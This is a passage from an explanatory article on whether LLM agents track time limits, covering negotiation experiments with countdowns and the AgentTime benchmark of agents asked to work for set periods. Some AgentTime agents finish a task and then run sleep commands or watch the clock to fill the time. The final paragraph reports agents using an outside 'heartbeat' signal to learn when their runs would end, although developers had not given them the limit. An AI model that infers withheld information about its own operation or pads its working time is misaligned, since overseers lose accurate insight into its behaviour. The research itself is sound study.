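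Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a message on every turn that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. The message contained no number and never changed, so the agents couldn't use it to judge when to become more flexible. They still made more deals with it than with the countdown. This also suggests that the agents needed a push to settle sooner more than they needed to know exactly how much time was left.

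In May 2026, the team tried two other kinds of help on three models. One was a reminder of the total time limit on every turn. The other was an instruction to work out, before acting, how much time had been used and how much was left. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each kind of help has its own comparison runs from the same period because results for the same model varied over time.

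| Model | Limit stated once | With extra help | With a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reminder | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, reminder | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, reminder | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1, own calculation | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, own calculation | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, own calculation | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

Reminders were much less useful than a countdown. Asking for a calculation helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than showing it the time did, but did not help GPT-5-mini. When messages no longer used up speaking time, asking for it reduced GPT-5-mini's success rate from 95–98% to 21–60%, depending on the limit.

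The main comparison covered ten configurations of seven models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1-chat-latest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at three levels of reasoning, and Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning. Newer models have since replaced them. The countdown made a statistically significant difference in only five of the ten configurations, and in two of those it raised the share of deals from zero to less than 4%.

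In four of the other five, the pairs almost never reached a deal, with or without a countdown, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit. GPT-5, for example, reasoned for so long that its negotiations averaged only two or three messages. Qwen3-8B without reasoning is the clearest case of no effect, reaching a deal in 31.3% of negotiations without a countdown and 31.7% with one.

### How far the negotiators resemble an agent without a clock

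The negotiators are only loosely comparable to the time-unaware drivers and robots. They had the whole conversation, the time limit and the time each word used up, whereas a driver that sees only its slot cannot calculate the time left. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did much better when told to work out the time left, which shows that it already had at least some of the information it needed.

These models had also learned their behaviour in other training, not from repeated negotiations under the same deadline. The task was new to them, so the best fixed policy doesn't predict what they will do, and conflicting updates at timeouts can't explain their mistakes.

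A negotiator that turns down a reasonable offer with seconds to go resembles a driver that keeps queueing on the last step. Sehgal and colleagues did not find the opposite mistake, gambling while there is still plenty of time. They also did not compare the models with human negotiators, who might hold out too long as well if they heard the deadline only once.

### Agents asked to work for a set time

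In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested more recent models on 222 tasks, including programming, computer use and research. They asked each agent to work on each task for three different periods, ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check the time at any point.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in working time when the request was 16 times longer |
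|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times too long or too short | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how much time it was asked to spend. It typically ran for almost twice the requested time on the shortest requests and about a third of it on the longest. Plotted against requested time, its working time was close to the flat line that an agent ignoring its clock would produce. It kept much closer to the requested time on open-ended tasks, where there was always something left to improve.

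GPT-6 Astra kept to the time far better, but didn't always spend it working. Of the 158 Astra runs whose records Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, 14 appeared to finish the task and then ran a sleep command. In another 74, the agent spent time rechecking earlier work. Fable 5.1 once found an answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then checked the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

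Waiting can be a reasonable response to such a request, because the agent has done the task and the user asked it to continue for the full period. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, the agents scored the same after the longest request as after the shortest. But stopping early can be a mistake. On one computer-use task, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

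*AgentTime* measures whether agents work for as long as they are told, which is different from meeting a deadline. Running late usually had no consequences, so agents had no reason to gamble at the last minute. Each agent also attempted each task only once per requested period, with a single wording of the instruction.

A separate test shows how much the agents depend on outside clues to the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them how long they had taken on 23 finished tasks. With the full record in view, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the agents had to judge from their own work, without timestamps and other clues, it was off by a factor of 5.4 and the other two by about 2.6.

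Capable agents that aren't told their time limit may try to find it out. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. These agents used an outside signal, which the investigators called a "heartbeat", to find out when their runs would end. A developer therefore can't assume that leaving the time limit out of such an agent's input will keep the agent from learning it.
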